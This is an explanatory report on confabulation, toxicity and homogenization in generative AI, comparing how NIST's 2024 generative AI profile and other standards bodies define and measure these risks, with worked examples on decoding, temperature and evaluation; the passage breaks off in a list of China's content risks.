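# Confabulation, Toxicity and Homogenization in Generative AI: Definitions, Cases and Measurement

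## What are confabulation, toxicity and homogenization?

Confabulation, toxicity and homogenization are three faults in the output of generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Confabulation is false output presented with confidence, or output that contradicts its source or itself. Many researchers call it "hallucination". Toxicity is hateful, demeaning, threatening or abusive content. Homogenization is unwanted similarity among the outputs of one model, among several models, or among the people who use them.

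*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists all three among the risks that generative AI creates or worsens. Confabulation is mostly a problem of text, as NIST observes, since someone who asks for a picture may well want a scene that never happened. The examples below therefore come from chatbots and the language models behind them.

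### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for each token that could come next, given the text so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this loop. The loop itself does not check the text against a record of facts, although developers can attach a search engine.

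A program can pick the next token in two basic ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less likely one. Suppose the candidates are three names with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding outputs the most probable name every time, and sampling outputs it about two times in three.

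A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) writes the resulting probabilities as softmax(z/T), where z stands for the scores and T for the temperature. In the example, the leading name's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2, but the order of the candidates stays the same. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes in its account of decoding that temperature changes how widely the program explores the model's probabilities but doesn't change the model's knowledge. If the leading name is false, a lower temperature makes the program give that false answer more often.

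The scores come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. In the next stage, post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples or reward it for outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and computer code, where a correct answer can be verified, they can reward correctness directly. All of these methods change the model's probabilities, whereas temperature affects only how the output is drawn from them.

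A chatbot is more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some products also include a filter that blocks harmful text, so a model may generate an insult that no user sees. A test of the model alone can therefore give a different result from a test of the product.

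### Three different comparisons

Deciding whether an output is a confabulation means comparing it with the facts or with a source, and the two can disagree. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would mark it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that every such verdict assumes a reference and a rule for handling conflicts between sources. Relative to that reference, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and one false claim makes the output a hallucination.

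The word "confidently" in the definition matters too, because a chatbot that abstains by replying "I don't know" misleads nobody about the facts. Researchers have often overlooked this distinction. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers on text from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

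Toxicity is judged against a social norm, so whether a sentence is true does not determine whether it is toxic. Norms also differ between groups. In the data behind *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than members did to content about Asian people. For content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher ratings than members did. Readers therefore need to know whose norm a toxicity score reflects.

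Detecting homogenization requires comparing at least two outputs, and usually many, and the person comparing them must first decide which differences count. Two stories may share almost no words and still have the same plot. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines functional diversity by whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different for the task at hand.

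### Classifiers and judge models

People can make all three comparisons by hand, but not for hundreds of thousands of outputs, so evaluators use software for much of the work. A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes Perspective API, a Google service, as the most widely used tool for measuring toxicity in research on language models. Its makers asked people to rate internet comments on a scale from very toxic to very healthy, and trained the program to predict the ratings. They defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably make people leave a discussion, as quoted by Discourse, a maker of forum software. Google built the service to help human moderators, and researchers later used it on the output of language models. It will run only until December 31, 2026, according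 to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers will not be able to repeat older measurements with the same tool.

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses simple prompts for this. The judge receives a comment from a news website and must reply with one letter, from A (not toxic) to D (very toxic), with B meaning "hard to say". One version also includes the comment it replies to. Perspective's standard for toxicity comes from thousands of human ratings, whereas much of a judge model's standard comes from the wording of its prompt, which anyone can read and change.

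Judge models are inexpensive, fast and adaptable. An evaluator can ask one to find contradictions with a source document or to decide whether two poems differ. When Jain and colleagues told judge models which kind of difference mattered for each task, the verdicts on 105 pairs of responses correlated at 0.90 or higher with the majority view of human raters. The study was small and used fairly short tasks, and agreement was weaker for creative writing.

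LLM judges have serious known weaknesses. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists tendencies to favour a response because of its place in the order and to favour text that the judge itself produced. Raw agreement rates can also make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of comments are harmless, a judge that marks every comment harmless agrees with people 90% of the time but detects no harmful comments. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that, across 541,000 judgments by 21 judge models, raw agreement overstated agreement beyond chance by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Some judges gave consistent verdicts but still had a strong position bias.

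### One question asked a hundred times

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 times, each time in a new conversation, who founded a small museum in a provincial town. The table shows four batches of answers it might give.

| Batch of 100 answers | Compared with the facts | Compared with a social norm | Compared with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different false names | Confabulation | No fault | No two alike |
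| One false name, 100 times | Confabulation | No fault | Identical, so every user gets the same error |
| The true name, 100 times | Correct | No fault | Identical, as the question requires |
| The true name with an insult, 100 times | Name correct | Toxicity | Name identical, as the question requires |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case similar to the batch of different false names. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The conflicting dates would give a user good reason for suspicion, but a user who asks only once sees a single precise date.

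Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detection method on this observation. They sample several answers to one question, group those with the same meaning and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. On the museum question, the 100 different names would give the largest possible spread, while the same name every time would give a spread of zero, whether it was true or false. Repeating the question therefore exposes arbitrary errors, but distinguishing a consistently false answer from a consistently true one requires finding out who founded the museum.

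Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as confabulation, and even two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, define the word differently. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, which excludes the single false name. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. By their test, both false batches would count, provided that no other wording brought out the true name. A model that wavers between a right and a wrong answer, which is Farquhar and colleagues' main example, would not count. This report uses a broader definition that includes both false batches.

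It is debatable whether the single false name is also a case of homogenization. A factual question should get the same answer each time, so the obvious fault is that the name is false. But the repetition can also make the error harder to notice. If 100 visitors each receive a different name, they may compare notes and discover the problem, but if they all receive the same wrong name, their agreement looks like confirmation.

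An insult attached to the founder's name breaks a norm but doesn't change the factual answer. An invented accusation, for example that the founder stole the collection, would be both abusive and false, so the same sentence would fail two comparisons.

If a model is asked for a poem about the museum, one hundred copies of the same poem would be a poor result, even if none were false or offensive. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories according to the variety that a user could reasonably want. A user who asks "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" needs no variety in the answer. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, so a model that always returns the same one is accurate but narrow. Solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods but should reach the same answer, while riddles can differ in nearly everything.

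Random sampling does not guarantee useful variety. When Jain and colleagues asked for a metaphor involving time, the models they tested repeatedly produced the same idea, a river, in different words under ordinary sampling.

Many requests need answers that are consistent in some respects and varied in others. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should give the same facts about drug interactions and refuse to suggest a dangerous dose, but the treatments offered should cover a wide range. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes a method that sets the sampling temperature according to how much diversity the context calls for, with casual conversation and factual questions as its two cases. A single temperature for a whole answer would not resolve Dhingra's example, because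 the same reply needs both consistency and variety.

### Standards bodies, frameworks, laws and benchmarks

A standards body publishes agreed definitions, requirements or test methods so that people in different places use terms and measurements in the same way. Its documents are usually voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, is a standards body for many technologies. It released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023. The 2024 profile applies that framework to generative AI and lists suggested actions for organisations that build or use the technology.

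An organisation can choose whether to follow a voluntary framework for identifying and handling risks, but a court or regulator can enforce the duties that a law imposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI risk management was still largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. A benchmark is a fixed test that evaluators give to many models and score by the same rule. If the museum put a chatbot on its website, its staff might choose to follow a framework and check a sample of answers every month. A law might require them to tell visitors that they were talking to a machine. A benchmark might report the share of 1,000 questions about museums that each of 20 chatbots answered correctly, which would help the staff choose a product but would place no duty on anyone.

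NIST works on tests as well as frameworks. In January 2026 it invited comments on draft guidance for running automated benchmarks on language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these benchmarks as a common way to measure models that cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation. The practices in the draft are again voluntary. Later that year NIST launched its own programme to evaluate models on test data they had not been exposed to, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The data is kept secret because a model trained on the questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text.

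## How does NIST define the three risks?

NIST published two versions of its generative AI profile in 2024, and they define the three risks differently. It released the draft on April 29, invited comments until June 2, and withdrew the draft on July 26, when the final version replaced it. Both versions list 12 risks, but NIST reworded several definitions and moved hateful speech to another category. As a result, some outputs fit only the draft definitions and others fit only the final ones.

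### The framework behind the profile

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers AI of every kind. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and mapping means working out how people will use a system and whom it could harm. Each function has numbered subcategories. Under Measure 2.11, for example, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.

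A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. The generative AI profile lists suggested actions under the relevant subcategories of the framework. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST limited the final list to risks for which evidence existed in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

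The table shows where each version places the outputs that matter here.

| Output | Draft category (April 2024) | Final category (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| False statements presented with confidence | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Hateful or stereotyping language | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Threats and incitement | Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
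| Degrading or abusive images | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content |
| Unwanted uniformity | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

### Confabulation: from training by-product to natural result

In the draft's list of risks, NIST defined confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The final definition keeps those words and adds "by which users may be misled or deceived". In a longer discussion in both versions, NIST extends the term to outputs that depart from the input or contradict earlier statements in the same conversation. NIST prefers "confabulation" partly because some commenters objected that the more common term, "hallucination", attributes human traits to software.

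NIST changed its explanation of what causes confabulation more than its definition. In the draft, NIST wrote that confabulations are "not an inherent flaw of language models themselves" and attributed them to next-word prediction during pre-training. In the final text, NIST calls them "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". These models produce outputs that approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, and a statistically likely sentence can be true or false. NIST considers the problem most relevant to long answers to open-ended questions and to subjects that require expertise or a lot of context.

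The draft and the final version both attribute false output to next-word prediction. The draft separated the model from its training, which suggests that a different training method might remove the fault. The final wording gives an organisation more reason to expect false output from any model of this type and to plan checks for it. However, NIST says only that statistical prediction "can" produce errors and gives no rate, so the wording does not establish that they are unavoidable.

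Neither account explains why models state false answers confidently. Next-word prediction can explain why a model gives a wrong name, but the model would say "I don't know" instead if training had made that response likely enough. A full explanation would have to show why a definite answer is so often more likely than "I don't know".

The final discussion also adds a kind of confabulation in which a language model might generate a false statement that it is human, and a user might believe that another person is writing the replies.

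### Doubtful answers, lucky guesses and fiction

Suppose the museum's chatbot replies that the founder may have been Anna Berg but that it isn't certain, and the name is wrong. The reply is false, but it isn't a confabulation, because both versions of the definition require a confident statement. However, NIST does not define confidence. The word could refer to the phrasing, which users can see, or to the probability the model assigned to the name, which they usually can't. A model can state a name without hedging even when it assigned that name a probability of only 30%. The phrasing seems the better test because NIST is concerned about people being misled.

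NIST writes that users believe false content "often" because of the confident response, so some users may still believe a hesitant one. NIST's longer account also doesn't require confidence when the output conflicts with its input. If the staff give the chatbot a document that names the founder and it tentatively offers a different name, that account still covers the answer.

Under both versions, a lucky guess is not a confabulation because its content is true. Suppose a model has four equally plausible names for the founder of each of 100 museums, one of them correct, and it picks one at random each time and states it as fact. About 75 answers will be wrong, and only those are confabulations, even though the model guessed every time. Counting false answers is a reasonable way to measure how often the model is wrong, but it is less useful for predicting the error rate on harder questions.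 With ten plausible names instead of four, the same guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

NIST closes part of this gap by counting invented reasoning and citations as confabulation. If the chatbot guesses the right name but cites a book that does not exist, the citation is still a confabulation, and an evaluator who marks only the final answer would miss it.

Fiction is harder to classify. If a visitor asks for a story in which a pirate founded the museum, the chatbot may write one in a confident narrator's voice. Read literally, the draft definition covers this story, since the content is false and the prose expresses no doubt. The short definition in the final version's list of risks can be read to exclude it, because that definition mentions misled users and the visitor knows the story is invented. But in the final version's longer discussion, NIST again defines confabulation as false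 content that a system presents confidently, with no condition about users, which would include the story.

NIST's footnote allows for invented pictures, audio and video but does not mention written stories, so it does not settle whether they count as false. The sensible reading is that an output is false only if it is presented as a statement about the real world, but NIST does not state this condition. Readers must also decide how to treat a story that a user posts online without a label, since the people it misleads are not users of the chatbot.

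One change made the definition broader than it probably needed to be. In the draft, confabulation included outputs that diverge from "the source input", which suggests a document or a set of facts. The final text replaced that phrase with "the prompts or other input". If a user asks for a 100-word story and gets 300 words, the output has diverged from the prompt. Most people would call that a failure to follow instructions, but an auditor who applied the definition literally would count it as a confabulation.

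### How toxicity lost its name

The draft profile did define toxicity, as "negative, disrespectful, or unreasonable content or language" that a system creates or that someone deliberately programs into it. This closely resembles the definition used by Perspective API, Google's classifier for online comments, with "negative" in place of "rude". NIST linked the passage to a Google page about toxicity.

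That definition is very broad. A fair review that calls an exhibition dull is negative, and so is an accurate report of a bad medical result. The definition may suit a forum moderator who wants to know which comments will drive people away, but a chatbot must sometimes deliver unwelcome information.

The final profile has no category with "toxicity" in its name. NIST placed "hateful and disparaging or stereotyping content" under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, alongside threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm and recommendations to break the law. Content no longer counts as a risk merely because it is negative. A harsh review of an exhibition, for example, would not count unless "disparaging" covers criticism of exhibitions as well as of people.

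NIST's reason for concern changed too. In the draft, NIST associated toxic speech with representational harm, the damage done by portraying a group in a demeaning or distorted way. In the final text, it first says that such speech could fuel dangerous or violent behaviour, then adds representational harm. NIST also links every risk to characteristics of trustworthy AI. It links the category that now contains hateful speech to safety, security and resilience, but not to fairness, which it assigns to the category containing bias.

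NIST places stereotyping content in the hateful category but discusses stereotyped images of people under harmful bias, with a cross-reference between the two. An organisation that follows these categories might assign hateful language to its safety team and bias to another team, and both teams could easily overlook stereotypes.

The final profile splits toxicity, meaning hateful, demeaning, threatening or abusive output, across more than one category. It groups hate with threats, which the draft did not, but puts degrading images in a separate category. The category that covers hate and threats also includes output that isn't toxic, such as a polite explanation of how to commit insurance fraud. A toxicity classifier would probably give that explanation a low score, so a low toxicity score cannot show that a system has avoided the whole category.

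A footnote in the final profile that sorts the risks into broader groups still uses the draft name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". NIST also suggests testing with a benchmark it calls "Real Hateful or Harmful Prompts". This is probably RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, which readers would have trouble finding under NIST's name.

### Quoted slurs and polite insults

NIST's draft definition of toxicity refers to disrespectful "language", while the final definition refers to hateful "content". The difference could matter if a history teacher asks a museum's chatbot what a 1920s poster says, and the chatbot accurately quotes a slur from it while explaining who used the word and against whom. Under the draft definition, the slur alone could make the answer toxic. The final definition makes it easier to consider the whole answer and conclude that it is not hateful.

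NIST defines the risk as difficulty in controlling public exposure to toxic content, and a pupil who reads an answer that quotes a slur has been exposed to it. Neither version of the definition distinguishes between using a slur and quoting one. The distinction matters because an organisation that counts every appearance of certain words will penalise history lessons, court reports and discussions of racism.

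The opposite difficulty arises when a toxic statement is polite. Suppose a chatbot writes, courteously and with expressions of regret, that people from a certain region are less intelligent than others. The answer contains no rude words, so under the draft's main definition an evaluator would have to argue that it is disrespectful or unreasonable. The final definition is clearly better here because the words "disparaging or stereotyping" cover the statement directly. It also works better on the harsh but fair review.

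NIST acknowledges that hate is difficult to measure. It suggests that evaluators model measurement error to check whether a metric captures the concept it is meant to measure, and draw on expert knowledge for complex social concepts "such as hateful content". For the poster, this could mean asking historians and members of the targeted group to label examples as quotation or abuse, then checking whether the classifier separates the two.

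### Homogenization: quality and distribution

In the draft, NIST described homogenization as "undesired homogeneity in data inputs and outputs resulting in degraded quality of outputs". In the final version, NIST defines it as "undesired homogeneity that skews system or model outputs" and adds that these outputs may be erroneous, lead to poorly founded decisions or amplify harmful biases.

The difference matters when every answer is correct. If the museum's chatbot gives the founder's true name 100 times, that is not a fault under either version. But suppose 100 people ask it to name one Spanish-speaking country and it always names Mexico. No single answer is poor quality, so the draft definition does not clearly cover this case. Under the final definition, an evaluator can call the outputs skewed because the chatbot never gives the 20 or so other correct answers.

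NIST doesn't specify who decides whether the skew is "undesired", or how. The skew doesn't matter to someone filling in a crossword, but it does to a teacher using the chatbot to assign a country to each pupil. Jain and colleagues judge by the variety a user could reasonably want. That rule works for a single user, but the teacher's problem is visible only in the answers for the whole class.

In the final text, NIST writes that overly homogenized outputs "can themselves be incorrect", so the same batch of answers can be both confabulated and homogenized, as when a chatbot repeats a false name 100 times. A museum that counted each kind of fault separately would count some answers twice if it added the two figures together.

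NIST's draft listed "the promotion of select opinions or values at scale" as a result of homogenization, along with similar aesthetic styles and less diverse content. The corresponding sentence in the final profile keeps only the last two. A chatbot that gave millions of people the same political opinion would still fit the general description of overly uniform output, but an organisation working from NIST's examples might test for repetitive prose and not for repeated opinions.

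Homogenization also covers problems of different sizes, from a single model that writes in one style to many employers screening applicants with the same model, where one error can exclude a person everywhere. NIST uses "algorithmic monoculture" for repeated use of the same model in important decisions such as hiring and lending, which makes failures more likely to occur together. It describes this as a risk to a whole ecosystem, beyond any one organisation. Testing one model thoroughly would not reveal how many employers use it. Yet in the footnote that sorts the risks into groups, NIST puts homogenization among technical faults of models, while noting that some risks belong to several groups.

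### Do bias and homogenization reinforce each other?

NIST wrote in the draft that toxicity and bias can lead to homogenization, but in the final text it describes bias and undesired homogenization as "mutually reinforcing." It does not estimate how strong the effect is in either direction.

A small calculation shows how it could work. Suppose 70% of the sentences about chief executives in a model's training data use "he" and 30% use "she", and the model learns these proportions exactly. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces them. At a temperature of 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

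0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%

The setting that made the output more uniform also worsened the imbalance. Greedy decoding would produce "he" every time. Homogenization can therefore amplify bias, as NIST says.

The low temperature reduces variety here only because the training data was already imbalanced. If the data had been split evenly, squaring the probabilities would leave them at 50% each. In this sense, the bias contributes to the uniformity. This can become a loop if developers train a second model on the first one's output. At the same temperature, the second model would use "he" about 97% of the time, and a third model trained on the second would reach 99.9%.

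This supports NIST's claim for cases where the bias is an uneven choice between alternatives and some process favours the more common one. Other biases can occur without uniform outputs. NIST counts poorer performance in some languages as harmful bias, and a chatbot could make more mistakes in Welsh than in English without any two being alike. A model could also open every cover letter with the same sentence without disadvantaging any group. Uniformity can even reduce bias, as when an employer asks every applicant the same interview questions instead of letting a model invent different ones for men and women.

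A shared category is therefore useful for the chief executive example but not for the others. An organisation could measure differences between demographic groups and report progress on "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" without checking whether its system gives everyone the same answer. Reporting bias and uniformity separately would avoid this.

NIST also changed how it linked homogenization to model collapse. In the draft, it described collapse as the loss of outliers or unique data points when developers train models on the output of earlier models, and warned that this could make outputs more uniform and threaten specific groups. In the final profile, NIST added that homogenized content can itself contribute to collapse. It also wrote that collapse can occur when training "over-relies" on synthetic (model-generated) data, which implies that some amount may be acceptable.

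The chief executive calculation gives a simplified picture of how sameness can pass from one model to the next. A low temperature can cause it, but so can chance, which can remove rare items even when no setting favours common ones. At a temperature of 1, the expected share of "he" would stay at 70% in every generation. But each new model learns from a limited sample, and a rare item missing from one sample cannot return unless someone adds fresh data. Experiments have tested how quickly rare items disappear and how far real data prevents this.

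NIST dropped the draft's useful reference to specific groups from the corresponding passage in the final text. If people rarely write in a dialect, for example, it will make up little of the training data and may be among the first to disappear. The loss of variety then falls mainly on groups that already had little representation, which is probably the strongest reason to consider bias and homogenization together.

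### What NIST suggests organisations do

The final profile contains well over a hundred suggested actions. NIST gives each one a code for its place in the framework (GV for govern, MS for measure, MG for manage) and tags it with the risks it addresses. The table describes three actions for each risk. One of them refers to fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.

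| Risk | Suggested action | What the organisation must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Set minimum thresholds for performance and use them in deciding whether to deploy a system (GV-1.3-002) | The thresholds |
| Confabulation | Avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001) | How broad a test must be |
| Confabulation | Check sources and citations in outputs before deployment and during use (MS-2.5-003) | How many to check, and how often |
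| Hateful content | Label a sample of real outputs by hand to measure how common denigration is (MS-2.11-002) | The sample size and the labelling rules |
| Hateful content | Verify that fine-tuning does not weaken safety controls (MS-2.7-008) | The test, and how much change is acceptable |
| Hateful content | Analyse outputs for harmful content (MG-2.2-005) | The method and the meaning of "harmful" |
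| Homogenization | Keep an updated ranking of risks, possibly with special levels for model collapse and algorithmic monoculture (GV-1.3-005) | The levels and what each one requires |
| Homogenization | Verify that the training data contains no duplicates, especially among synthetic items (MS-2.10-003) | How similar two items must be to count as duplicates |
| Homogenization | Assess the ratio of synthetic to other training data and check that the data is not too uniform (MS-2.11-005) | The acceptable ratio and the measure of uniformity |

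The nine actions contain no numbers, and they vary in how much guidance they give. Checking citations is a specific task that the museum's staff could start right away, but analysing outputs for harmful content is closer to restating the goal.

NIST had good reason to leave out numbers, because it wrote the profile for every sector, and a hospital needs stricter limits than a company that makes games. Different actions also apply to different firms, since only a firm that builds a model can change its training data. But without numbers, an action can be ineffective. Suppose that one in every thousand of the museum chatbot's answers denigrates somebody, and the staff label a random sample of 200. The probability that the sample contains no such answer is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The staff would have followed NIST's suggestion and would most likely conclude that there was no problem.

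The homogenization actions also omit the simplest test, which is to ask the system the same question many times and compare the answers. The museum could do that without the developer's help. One of the three actions concerns the ranking of risks, and the other two concern training data, which few users of a commercial model can inspect. NIST itself observes that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources.

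The tags can also mislead. Action MS-2.11-001 recommends benchmarks for stereotyping, denigration and hateful content, but it is tagged only for bias and homogenization. An organisation that filtered the list for "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" would miss it, even though it is one of the few actions that name particular tests for hateful output. Anyone working on hateful content should therefore read the entries for bias too.

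### The move to "super intelligence" and a new draft

Since the final profile appeared, the US government has ordered changes to the content and name of NIST's framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The instruction concerned the framework itself and did not mention the generative AI profile or any of the three risks.

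In the profile, NIST connects confabulation with misinformation, which it describes as false or misleading content that people produce or spread unintentionally. It puts homogenization in the same category as harmful bias. The profile also reproduces a subcategory of the framework, Map 1.2, which says that teams should reflect "demographic diversity". Deleting that phrase would not change the definition of homogenization, but removing the whole subject of bias would also remove the problem to which NIST attached homogenization.

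The name change came from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order is meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term.

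The official usage of "superintelligence" conflicts with the ordinary one. AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Federal agencies now apply it to software already in use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a framework for examiners that covers "Super Intelligence (SI)" in credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). A reader who first saw the term there might expect a far more capable system than a bank's chatbot.

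Not all agencies have made the change, and Giella found in December that some still wrote "AI". NIST's own website mixed the two terms. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page updated the day after the order, had the new title but still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". For now, finding US guidance on these risks may require searching for both terms.

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, and asked for public comment.

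## How do other standards bodies and governments define them?

Across the two versions, NIST defines confabulation, replaces toxicity with a list of prohibited content, and says little about homogenization. Other bodies follow this pattern more often for toxicity and homogenization than for confabulation. Many use the word "hallucination", but few define it. Hateful content appears mostly in lists, and homogenization hardly appears at all.

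### Voluntary documents and binding rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish AI standards together. ISO/IEC 22989 sets out the basic vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk. All three are voluntary, but auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer can require the certificate in a contract.

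The vocabulary dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. ISO/IEC (2025) drafted an amendment on generative AI and put it to a vote between August 25 and November 17, 2025. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a German catalogue entry, lists the responsible European committee as JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run jointly. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an entry for the European version, lists a publication date of March 17, 2027.

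JTC 21 also writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Developers of general-purpose AI can also choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

Singapore's guidance is voluntary too. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, wrote the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) for organisations that build applications on language models. The kit draws on real tests by more than 30 companies.

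China's rules have more force. GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process by which providers file them with the authorities. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, explains that such standards become obligatory in practice once regulators rely on them. The underlying regulation is a set of Interim Measures from 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document with more practical detail.

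A provider that ignored the standard could therefore have trouble with its filing. But the standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing intensely and updating their models quickly.

### False output: a common word with few definitions

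Singapore's definition comes closest to NIST's. IMDA describes hallucination and inaccuracy as output that is wrong "with respect to universal facts or specific source documents". This covers both ways of judging the Sherlock Holmes answer but doesn't specify which takes precedence when they conflict.

IMDA doesn't require the false output to be confident. If the museum's chatbot hesitantly gives the wrong founder, the answer falls outside NIST's short definition but probably inside Singapore's. IMDA also treats fiction differently, giving hallucination in a poetry application as an example of a low-impact error, in contrast to hallucination in a medical chatbot. Invented content in a poem can therefore count as a hallucination, and the organisation allows for it by setting a lenient pass mark.

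One of IMDA's tests, which has no counterpart in NIST's definition, checks whether an application with a narrow purpose declines questions outside it. A shop's chatbot, for example, should not discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes, and even an accurate answer would fail. The test exists because an application that stays within its subject has fewer chances to be wrong.

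In China, the closest entry covers content that is "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". Mainstream perception is an odd test, because a false belief that most people share would pass it and a correct but surprising discovery might fail. The State Administration for Market Regulation also ties this entry to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. A separate entry covers "false and harmful information", but an error such as a wrong name for a museum's founder would hardly count as harmful. All providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, but the standard does not set a required accuracy rate.

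The draft amendment to the international vocabulary adds 17 entries, from "token" to "diffusion model", but none for hallucination, toxicity or homogenization. Yet ISO/IEC uses the word "hallucinations" in the same draft, where it states that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps to mitigate them. In RAG, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. If those documents are wrong, RAG may make an answer match them without making it true, and without a definition of hallucination it is unclear whether that counts as mitigation. An online shop that sells the draft describes hallucination on its product page, but the description is the shop's own.

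ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 don't define confabulation, toxicity or homogenization, but both include general objectives such as fairness, safety and robustness, under which a company could record any of the three risks. A company with a 42001 certificate must assess its AI risks and document the results. It decides which risks matter and how much of each to accept, so the certificate alone doesn't show that anyone measured how often a chatbot gives false answers.

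The EU code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among several model behaviours that could contribute to large-scale risk, again without defining it. In the United States, the Treasury's AI Lexicon of February 2026 includes the term for use in the financial sector. The law firm ZwillGen describes the lexicon as a common starting point for contracts and incident reports, but says it does not control how anyone interprets a law or contract.

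### Hateful content: lists and local tests

China's standard replaces a definition of toxicity with a list. It names 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, region, gender and health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
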